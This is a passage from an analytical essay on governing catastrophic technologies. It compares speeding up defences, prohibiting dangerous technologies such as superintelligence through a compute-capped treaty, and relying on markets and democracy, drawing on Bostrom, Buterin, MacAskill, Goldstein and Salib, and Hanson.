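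The example also assumes that the defence can come first, but nobody can tailor a vaccine to a virus that nobody has seen. Sandberg's answer is to work on defences, such as universal vaccines, that protect against whole classes of threat. When a defence can only come after the threat, developing it faster still shortens the exposure. Likewise, according to the original abstract of *Differential technology development*, the approach could be useful even late in a harmful technology's spread.

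Could a government double the rate at which a defence is developed? Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their technology forward by at least a decade, but he considers them poor models because superpowers paid for them during arms races. Solar power is a more peaceful example. Its early supporters kept paying for it while it was uncompetitive, and the price of a module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in volume cuts the price by almost 90%.

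Sandberg also sees an advantage in having many independent funders. If each of ten funders has only a 20% chance of recognising that a protective technology is worth backing, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The same calculation works against a ban. If each of ten developers has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous technology safe, there is an 89% chance that at least one goes ahead.

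### Defence without a central power

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed a version called "d/acc". The "acc" stands for "acceleration" and the "d" for several words, including "defensive", "differential", "decentralised" and "democratic". The d/acc research group traces the idea to his November 2023 blog post *My techno-optimism*, a response to the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin, reported that the post had inspired the incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for defensive start-ups.

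In the follow-up essay *d/acc* (2025), Buterin calls for technologies that favour defenders without giving more power to central authorities. He thinks free societies thrive when defence is easy, and he expects easy attack to lead to constant conflict until the strongest party rules everyone. Assadi named a strong advantage for defenders as one of the exceptions to Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control competition, and Buterin is in effect proposing to create that advantage.

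He distrusts central control partly because a central authority can itself create the danger. He notes that several governments funded experiments to make viruses more dangerous, and that such work may have caused the Covid pandemic. A world authority that licensed virus experiments might license one that proves fatal.

Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry devices that detect the virus in a single breath. About 60% of people follow basic advice to wear a mask when the device finds the virus nearby and to stay at home if they test positive. This brings the average number of people each patient infects below one, so the outbreak dies away. The method works even if many people ignore the advice, because the spread of the virus depends on average behaviour. It would not work against a danger that let one careless person kill everyone.

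### Telling protection from danger

Speeding up protective technologies requires recognising them, and experts have often failed to do so. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist who worked in the 1960s on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors thought the work was harmless and let him publish it, and American engineers used it in designing a stealth bomber.

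Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to speed up includes surveillance, which he thought would help enforce regulations, and superintelligence, which he thought would shorten the dangerous interval between nanotechnological weapons and the defences against them. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) observes that many people see surveillance as a tool of tyranny and that few would now consider work on superintelligence protective. He wonders whether such judgements just follow the fears of the day. A country that feels safe behind a seemingly defensive missile shield may be readier to strike first, and even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side.

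Mistakes of this kind can cancel most of the benefit. In the arrival example, a subsidy that doubles $b$ raises the odds from 50% to 67%, but one that doubles $a$ by mistake lowers them to 33%. If the funder picks the right technology 60% of the time, the odds average only 53%. Having many funders doesn't solve this, since a single mistaken enthusiast can pay for a dangerous project.

The effect on risk is much easier to predict for some technologies than for others. Nielsen accepts that flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk. Sandberg expects better forecasts when the risk follows from a technology's defining features, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch what happens. Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators keep reassessing each line of work. These points favour modest, well-understood defences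 over bets on technologies that might transform everything.

Many technologies also serve both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of software that finds security flaws, which can help one person repair a system and another break into it. In the arrival example, research that doubles both rates leaves the chance that the defence arrives first at 50%, but cuts average exposure from 5 years to 2.5. Bostrom called advances that help both sides equally "neutral" for security. That is right if the weapon's first use would be fatal, but too pessimistic if harm accumulates while people wait for a defence.

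With such technologies, who gets to use them first may matter more than when someone invents them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, asks whether defenders can use a new capability before harmful uses spread. Defenders can have a head start only if someone temporarily restricts everyone else's access to the capability.

Nielsen has since suggested a different model, based on how societies deal with fire, in a February 2026 essay quoted in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026). Societies change the world around matches, through building materials, monitoring and institutions, rather than making the matches safe. This avoids the problem of dual use, because a fire-resistant building protects its occupants whatever the person with the match intends. But the fire code is compulsory, so a builder can't pay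 a fee to leave out the fire doors, and Nielsen admits that the code is expensive and that many people dislike it.

### Whether slowing a technology needs a ban

Sandberg would rather speed up good technologies than slow down bad ones, partly because researchers welcome new funding but fight any threat to the funding they already have. In principle, an overseer could fund defence heavily enough that it would not need to slow the dangerous technologies at all, since quadrupling $b$ gives the same 80% as doubling $b$ and halving $a$.

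*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) suggests where this approach stops working. The paper simulates a race between technologies that help states build nuclear weapons and technologies that detect the attempt. When the weapons technologies double in capability every three years, the risk that a state succeeds within ten years is 17%, and a large early investment in detection reduces it to about zero. When they double in just over two years, the same investment reduces the risk from 26% to 13%. When they double every seven months, the risk is about 39% with or without the investment. The paper concludes that the only workable options in that case may be to restrict the growth of the weapons technologies, for instance through export controls, or to reduce the demand for weapons.

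A technology can be slowed without a ban. Nielsen thinks opposition to nuclear power stopped or delayed some reactor technologies by making them too expensive to develop. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if it won't stop the people most determined to get around it.

If self-copying machines became easy to build before anyone had a defence, Bostrom wanted strict temporary limits on the underlying technology, with monitoring. He would also have accepted a pre-emptive attack on a state that refused to join. Sandbrink and colleagues also moved towards stricter wording. In 2022 they wrote of delaying dangerous technologies, and in the later versions they wrote "delay or halt".

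Buterin's original essay had no definite plan for slowing anything down. Critics worried about AI told him that this might be acceptable if powerful AI were fifty years away, but not if it were three. He found this the most compelling objection and answered it with two proposals. The first is legal liability for the harm AI does, which works like a charge and could fall on users, developers, or even the owners of computers that an AI system takes over. The second, if liability proved too weak, is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received fresh signatures every week from three major international bodies. The signatures would be valid for all such chips or for none, so that no army could exempt itself. Buterin calls this a "soft pause", though it would be a hard constraint on anyone who owns the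 chips. He regards both proposals as stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later, so the defences have to be ready by then.

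## The case for prohibition

Buterin wants a pause only to allow time to build defences. Supporters of prohibition think that for a few technologies there may never be an adequate defence, so the only safe course is to stop everyone from using or even developing them.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would forbid the most advanced AI, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI, but even they write that bans are usually not the best way to deal with a dangerous technology. They make an exception for superintelligence because they think a single failure could be final. They also expect superintelligence to produce at least one weapon that nobody can defend against in time.

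### What a ban can do that a price can't

An overseer that charges for a dangerous activity expects some people to pay and go ahead. That is acceptable if each act does a little damage and the money pays for repairs, but no payment could repair the damage from an act that killed everyone. Four countries that never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or that left it, have acquired nuclear weapons, yet the treaty still gets credit for keeping the number down. Scher and colleagues argue that even one such failure would be too many for a treaty on superintelligence.

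Some people also won't be deterred by any penalty. Someone who wants to destroy a city, whatever happens to them, will ignore a fine and can only be physically stopped.

A fixed limit is often simpler to police than a tax. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. As Scher and colleagues point out, a numerical cap avoids disputes over the meaning of a vaguer phrase. A tax rate is also a number, but to collect the tax, inspectors would have to measure every test accurately, because any error would change the amount owed. Under a cap, errors matter only for tests near the limit.

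Another difficulty is that once governments can negotiate exceptions, each has a reason to ask for one and can point to the last one granted. An official enforcing a rule with no exceptions can simply refuse. But few real bans have no exceptions, which weakens this argument.

### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a more general argument. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far through luck rather than care.

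In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. If the government had closed the physics departments, some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed why. The government could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs, and many cities would have been destroyed.

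Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

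Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade. A civilisation might recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true even if no black ball would change the long-run trajectory. Bostrom mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe, but he chose the lower threshold because he thinks it is already high enough to justify drastic measures.

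### Which dangers call for a ban

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types. They also differ in how well a tax would work.

In a "Type-1" vulnerability, such as the easy nuclear bomb, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring it about. Discouraging potential attackers reduces this risk only slightly. Suppose nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with some new weapon, and each tenfold range between 1 and 10,000 is equally likely. If 1,000 people are willing to use the weapon, the chance of devastation is $\log_{10}(1000)/4$, or 75%. If an overseer dissuades half of them, the chance falls only to 67%. Bostrom roughly estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

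In a "Type-2a" vulnerability, a few powerful actors have both the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which either side could have destroyed the other's missiles by striking first, so that fear alone might have started a war. A charge would have to outweigh a government's fear of annihilation, and somebody would have to collect it from a nuclear power. An authority strong enough to do that could instead order both sides to disarm, and send inspectors to check that they had.

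A "Type-2b" vulnerability arises when many people each do slight damage. An example is a world in which greenhouse gases cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming. Taxes suit this type well because dangerous levels of emissions take time to build up, the authority can hold polluters responsible afterwards, and a few polluters can escape being held responsible without causing disaster.

A "Type-0" vulnerability is a hidden danger in a technology that even well-coordinated people would choose to use. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. If such an error had hidden a way to ignite the atmosphere, neither a tax nor a ban would have helped, since nobody would have known what to tax or forbid.

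### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require two things that no civilisation has had. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual from preparing an act of mass destruction. His extreme illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. The second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate on the most serious matters, perhaps through a treaty body or one dominant superpower.

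He thinks a society might have to build both in advance. A blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow, leaving hours or days to respond. A government could build the surveillance system and leave it mostly switched off, although he admits that this would make tyranny easier.

He doesn't say that anyone should do this, all things considered, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for surveillance and global governance. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also rejects a general ban on technological progress, because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. As in 2004, he allows prohibition only a limited role. For instance, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, and have a few closely monitored companies make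 DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also warned that policies built around very unlikely extremes may go badly, as laws written for extreme cases do. The missing trend is evidence against a steady rise in vulnerability, but a black ball could appear without any trend. That makes the hypothesis hard to test against history, which is a good reason not to base worldwide surveillance on it alone. A ban on one named technology depends less on the hypothesis, because people can examine that technology's dangers directly.

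### Three proposals for AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories that day. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the full one-sentence text. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement doesn't say who would judge the consensus or check compliance.

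One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In a poll released with the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said 95% don't want a race to superintelligence. But this seems to be based on the poll's finding that only 5% support the present unregulated development, and someone who wants regulation can still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

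The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), launched a month earlier at the United Nations General Assembly, has more than 300 prominent signatories and the support of more than 90 organisations. It calls on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which are hard constraints on particular uses or behaviours of AI, with robust enforcement and an independent organisation to put them into practice. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Global call for AI red lines*, the letter does not propose specific lines. It also sets no conditions for lifting them. Leaving these terms open probably made the letter easier to sign, but governments still have to do all the difficult bargaining.

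### How the draft treaty would work

The draft by Scher and colleagues is far more detailed. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a system will be able to do that, and testing afterwards might be too late. So they limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, which inspectors can count.

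| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to two years |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Forbidden | More than two years |

Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to keep any larger cluster in a declared facility open to inspectors, so someone training a system in secret on one permitted cluster would need two years to reach the upper limit. That limit is low enough that between 50 and 100 existing systems had already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could go on using those systems but not retrain them heavily.

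A limit on operations weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes $10^{24}$ operations would take $10^{22}$ a little over four years later, and nobody checks below that point. The draft therefore also forbids research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It allows work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

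Research is harder to police than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. They also propose offering asylum to whistleblowers. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

The draft also brings back some of the bargaining that a clear line should prevent. A central technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it considers safe, even above the upper limit, unless the United States or China objected. Companies would have a strong incentive to describe their projects as medical. Inspecting a suspicious site would require the consent of the treaty's executive council, which at first would consist of only those two countries and would decide by consensus, so each could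 veto an inspection of itself. The draft relies on satellites, spies and informants to fill this gap. It allows sanctions against violators and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

Scher and colleagues focused on training because the AI systems of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to do much to advance AI research. Once systems can do that, they say, inspectors must also monitor what existing systems are doing, which is more intrusive and may not be feasible. AI has become much more capable since then, so a treaty signed now would probably need this monitoring too.

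### Where the proposals stood in late 2026

Governments had not turned any of the three into a treaty by early December 2026. In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). The deadline in the red lines letter will almost certainly pass without an agreement.

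The United States and China, whose consent the draft treaty needs most, have agreed to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House announced in September that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". So despite its name, the dialogue is about AI in general, not about whether to ban systems that surpass people.

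Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump told a meeting of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address AI's risks and keep it under human control.

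The nearest thing to a red line came a day later, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement would restrict only how armies use AI, not what companies build.

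### How long a ban should last

A permanent ban, such as the international protocol against lasers designed to blind people, has no planned end. A temporary ban ends on a set date unless someone renews it. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, begins its history of earlier appeals with the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. A conditional ban stays in force until certain conditions are met.

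The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a conditional ban. So do Scher and colleagues, although their treaty would legally have no end date. They suggest lifting the ban once researchers have shown over several years that they can make AI do what people intend, and agree on which methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the technology.

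Bostrom's analysis suggests how to choose among the three kinds. A vulnerability closes when people can afford a defence that keeps the damage tolerable, and a ban should last until then. If no defence is possible, the ban has to be permanent.

Critics can object that a conditional ban may outlast the danger that justified it. A stubborn minority could keep denying that scientists had reached a consensus, and scientists may be unable to show that superintelligence is safe without building some of it. Under the draft treaty, both the United States and China would have to agree to loosen the rules, so either could keep them in place for its own advantage. The draft calls for a review conference every three years and lets a country leave with a year's notice. But the right to leave is a weak safeguard, because a country that left would have to give up its large chip clusters and could face attack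 if it then worked towards superintelligence.

A better reply compares the two possible mistakes. If a ban lasts ten years too long, people lose ten years of benefits, including lives that better medicine might have saved, but if it ends too early, they could lose everything. This favours a long ban, provided it eventually ends. A rule that lapsed unless both governments renewed it would guarantee an end, but it would also let either government end the ban alone. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short, so they prefer a treaty that permits a long halt and lets leaders shorten it later.

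### Whether a ban favours the reckless

Another objection is that a ban stops the people who obey it, who are probably the more careful ones, and leaves the work to everyone else. Scher and colleagues accept that this is true of partial bans. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years.

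Their answer is to include every country and control the supply of AI chips. A single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory those chips need. Only countries that joined the treaty could buy AI chips, which they would use under supervision, so access to chips would be an incentive to accept the ban. Anyone who continued in secret would also have less money, fewer colleagues and little published research to draw on. This is a good answer as long as building dangerous AI takes thousands of specialised chips. If someone found a way to do it with a few ordinary computers, the objection would regain most of its force.

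The objection also depends on careful developers staying careful when nobody restrains them. Bostrom points out that in a race, the leader may have to choose between releasing an AI system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. Without a ban, careful developers may therefore behave much like the reckless ones.

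## The case for leaving the course to markets and democracy

A conditional ban requires someone to judge when its conditions hold, and a tax on ways of life requires someone to decide which ones to discourage. Some liberals would give neither job to a special overseer of the long run. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that market economies under democratic government are the best means of managing the far future, even one with advanced AI and colonies across space. They think people who write about the long run have underrated existing institutions.

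Goldstein and Salib want governments to use taxes on harmful activities, liability for damage, redistribution and antitrust law, which lets a government break up a company with too much market power. Most of these are soft constraints, and Bostrom would use some of them too. But in their scheme, elected governments adopt them through ordinary politics to fix particular problems, and nobody aims at a chosen long-run outcome. According to Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, a summary of an interview with the two, they also consider some soft constraints misguided, such as a tax on computing power or other taxes aimed specifically at AI.

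### Good institutions and good outcomes

Goldstein and Salib separate the question of what the far future should look like, including which values should prevail and who should own what, from the question of which institutions are most likely to lead to good results. They agree with MacAskill that nobody has a clear answer to the first, but they think people can answer the second without one, much as someone can design a fair trial without knowing which defendants are guilty. They complain that writers on the long run describe dangers in detail but leave out how institutions would respond to them.

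Goldstein and Salib use Karl Marx as an example. He correctly saw that early industrial society was putting pressure on wages and concentrating wealth, and with it power, in few hands. He projected these trends forward, predicted a crisis and called for an end to capitalism, but he did not account for how society would react. Voters built welfare states, and the economy produced jobs that nobody in the age of coal mining could have imagined, such as ultrasound technician. Wages are now far higher than in Marx's day and, Goldstein and Salib say, inequality is lower and political power more widely spread.

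This is a good warning against extending a trend without asking who will resist it, but it is weaker as evidence that liberal societies will cope next time. It is one case, and Bostrom's doubt about evolution's good record applies here too, since only survivors can look back.

Their explanation of why democracies redistribute wealth, taken from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, also gives a reason for doubt. When a revolution threatens, the rich would like to promise to pay higher taxes and fund generous transfers to the poor, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable because the vote is hard to take back. In this model, the poor gain the vote because they can revolt. If machines did most of the work and fighting, ordinary people could no longer threaten to strike or revolt.

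*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry, that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Goldstein and Salib reply that this theory fits the Gulf oil states, which own their oil and need few people to extract it. They argue that if citizens owned the AI systems, the government would still depend on those citizens, who could refuse to pay taxes or halt production. If a single private company owned everything, they add, voters could easily tax it.

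Both replies assume that elections still decide who governs. In Forethought's summary of the interview, Goldstein and Salib accept that advanced AI could make autocracy more competitive, because a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers would no longer need human supporters. That is a large concession, since such a ruler could also ignore the voters.

### What prices reveal

Goldstein and Salib's main argument for markets comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is tacit, meaning they can't put it into words. A nurse may not know how much extra pay would persuade her to work nights until a hospital makes an offer. On Hayek's stronger view, there is no fact to know until she chooses. Soviet planners lacked this knowledge, and their economy stagnated. A planner with advanced AI could process far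 more data, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that it could learn what people want without offering them choices at various prices.

Hayek's argument strengthens the case for charges over bans, but prices reflect only the wishes of people who buy and sell, which leaves out those not yet born. If investors expect a return of 5% a year, avoiding a million-dollar loss 200 years from now is worth only about $58 to them today.

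Goldstein and Salib consider this neglect of the future a market failure. They hope it will shrink as people live longer, since anyone who expects to live for thousands of years has a selfish reason to care about the distant future. That won't help in the coming decades, when MacAskill expects people to make the most consequential decisions.

Goldstein and Salib rely on taxes, liability and antitrust law for other market failures. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse worry that whoever first reaches the resources of space could keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib answer that Standard Oil and US Steel started with enormous advantages, but neither dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes. The comparison is less reassuring if the resource is matter or energy in general, which has no substitute, or if the owner is so far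 away that no government can enforce a breakup order.

Toby Ord has warned against expecting too much of markets. In January 2026 a reader named Simon, apparently Goldstein, commented on Forethought's viatopia essay that markets without failures would maximise social welfare. Ord replied that the theorems of welfare economics guarantee only an outcome in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. A world with one very rich person and eight billion miserable ones could meet that condition. To reach a good outcome, a government might have to redistribute wealth radically, and much of the benefit would then come from the redistribution. Simon agreed, and *Liberalism Forever* counts redistribution among the tools a liberal society needs.

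### Voting out mistakes

One of Goldstein and Salib's arguments for democracy comes from selectorate theory, which suggests that democracies should be better than dictatorships at paying for protection against catastrophe. Suppose a defence against pandemics costs $1 billion and is worth $100 to every resident. A dictator who depends on a thousand supporters can instead give each of them $1 million, which they will prefer. A president who needs fifty million votes could give each voter only $20, so the defence wins more support. However, the president gains no votes from the foreigners and future people whom the defence would also protect.

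Goldstein and Salib's argument from error correction is more important here. Most voters know little about policy, but they can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out without having to identify the best policy in advance. This will matter more in the far future, they argue, because people will be less certain which policies work, and a bad ruler who never aged could stay in power much longer.

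Karl Popper, whose piecemeal engineering MacAskill finds inadequate for the arrival of superintelligence, built much of his political theory on the same idea. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he cared less about who should rule than about how citizens could remove bad rulers without bloodshed. He favoured small reforms because people can see what each one does and correct it. Rebuilding a whole society at once changes so many things that nobody can tell which change caused which result.

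Virginia Postrel, in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), defends experimentation by everyone, not just governments. She contrasts "dynamism", in which people constantly create, discover and compete, with "stasis", a regulated society that values stability and control. In a dynamic society, many people try different things and others copy what works, so nobody has to pick the best way of living in advance.

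Liberal institutions may nevertheless need some hard constraints to survive. If every AI system could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create enough voters to win any election. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping the share of votes that AI systems can cast, or legally limiting how fast they reproduce. They would put many such rules in a constitution so that an ordinary majority couldn't repeal them. Bostrom worries similarly about uploads that copy themselves, but he would have a singleton restrain them.

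### Whether viatopia could justify a coup

Goldstein and Salib call some proposals for the long run "faint-heartedly liberal" because they sound liberal but could turn out illiberal in practice. One is MacAskill's viatopia, an intermediate state from which society could reach a near-best future.

Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group of well-meaning people who plan to seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. The plan has a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the greatest possible value. Keeping markets and democracy is certain to produce 45%. If a failed coup is worth nothing, the coup is worth 10% on average. But only the coup has any chance of reaching a formal viatopia, because 45% falls short of MacAskill's 50% threshold. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which plan a believer in viatopia should choose.

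The example is a good argument against treating the viatopia threshold as a goal, because anyone who simply maximised the chance of reaching it would choose the coup. Under that goal, moving a society from 49% to 51% counts fully, while moving it from 20% to 49% counts for nothing. But MacAskill doesn't tell anyone to maximise that chance. He defines viatopia in terms of expected value, and by that measure the liberal plan is clearly better. He also counts the route to an outcome as part of the outcome, so people who think a coup would taint everything after it can rule the coup out.

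In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of his views, MacAskill compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, because viatopia would establish a way of making decisions that allows experiment and leaves the result open. Goldstein and Salib would probably accept that, since they say long-term liberalism may be one form of viatopia.

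The larger disagreement is about the 45%. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but he expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of what the best feasible futures would. On those estimates, the world's present course is worth less than 10%, and the imaginary coup is worth slightly more. Goldstein and Salib invented the coup's odds, and MacAskill wants safeguards against coups, so this isn't a reason to stage one. But their example favours liberalism mainly because they assumed that liberalism would do well.

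MacAskill's estimate is low because he thinks a great future needs many things to go right at once. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, so doing badly on any one of them loses most of the value. With ten equally important factors, a society would have to get each about 92% right to reach 45% overall. Goldstein and Salib reply, without relying on optimism, that even if liberal institutions achieve only 10% of what is possible, they are still the best choice if no other institutions would achieve more. To defeat this argument, MacAskill would have to name better institutions, but his list of viatopian conditions consists mostly of results rather than institutions.

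### Whether reflection would have to stop growth

Goldstein and Salib make a similar complaint about the long reflection, in which a safe society would first work out what to aim for. Liberal societies tend to grow, and growth changes them. At 3% a year, output would be about 370 times larger after 200 years. A society that spent those 200 years preparing for change on that scale would have to block growth, or the change would arrive before it was ready. They ask whether blocking growth would mean banning AI development and the settlement of space.

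Another critique, *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, examines how people might carry out the plan badly, even against its inventors' intentions.

MacAskill's description of the reflection answers part of the objection. In an interview quoted in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, he places it after humanity has gained far greater technological power and intelligence than it has now, so much of the growth would come first. In *The Precipice*, Ord asks only that people be confident about the broad shape of the future they are aiming for before they take any bold step that may be irreversible. They could go on inventing medicines and building cities while they reflect.

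Growth at 3% a year couldn't last through the longest versions of the reflection. After 10,000 years, output would be about $10^{128}$ times today's, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. MacAskill now thinks superintelligence could make the reflection short, but the problem remains because superintelligence might also speed up growth. At 30% a year, output would grow 360-fold in about 22 years.

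The growth figure doesn't refute what Ord and MacAskill wrote, but the worry about illiberal means is harder to answer. MacAskill imagined tens of thousands of years in which nobody really tries to move to the stars. Some people would want to go, and stopping them would require a hard constraint on a scale that no government has attempted. If only voluntary restraint is acceptable, the first group to leave would end the period of reflection for everyone.

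Goldstein and Salib also consider leaving the reflection to a superintelligent AI, which might do millions of years' worth of human thinking in an hour. This arrangement is illiberal if people must obey the AI's conclusions, but if the AI can only argue for them in public, people may not believe it.

### Hanson's fear of a competent world government

Robin Hanson distrusts an overseer for a different reason. He fears what will happen to cultures that no longer have to compete, while Bostrom's concern is that competition will wipe out much of what people value.

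In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that humanity owes its success to natural selection among cultures. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. They changed slowly, and war, famine and disease often destroyed those whose customs worked badly. Since then, most have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. This culture changes fast, and because the world is rich and peaceful, bad customs rarely destroy the people who hold them. He calls the result "cultural drift".

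Firms still compete, so technology and business methods keep improving. The problem is shared norms, which no individual can easily change. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a listener's outline of one of Hanson's talks, begins with the biological comparison behind this argument, which is that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures.

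Hanson's best example is falling fertility. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish, which double every twenty years, would eventually take over. A group of 400,000 growing at that rate would number about 13 billion after 300 years.

He once hoped that a better kind of government could prevent this decline. He invented "futarchy", in which voters choose goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries that if futarchy worked, a world government using it to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, while cultural drift shrank humanity "comfortably toward extinction". An incompetent world government would be less dangerous, because it probably wouldn't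 last.

*Dangers of Competent Governance* also describes strong government as the most promising cure for cultural drift Hanson can think of, if people give it the right goal. He expects places that choose good goals to thrive and places that choose bad ones to decline faster, which would favour good goals in the long run. This works only while there are several places. If ten independent regions each have an even chance of choosing a ruinous goal, the chance that all ten do so is about one in a thousand, whereas a single world government with the same odds has an even chance of ruining everyone.

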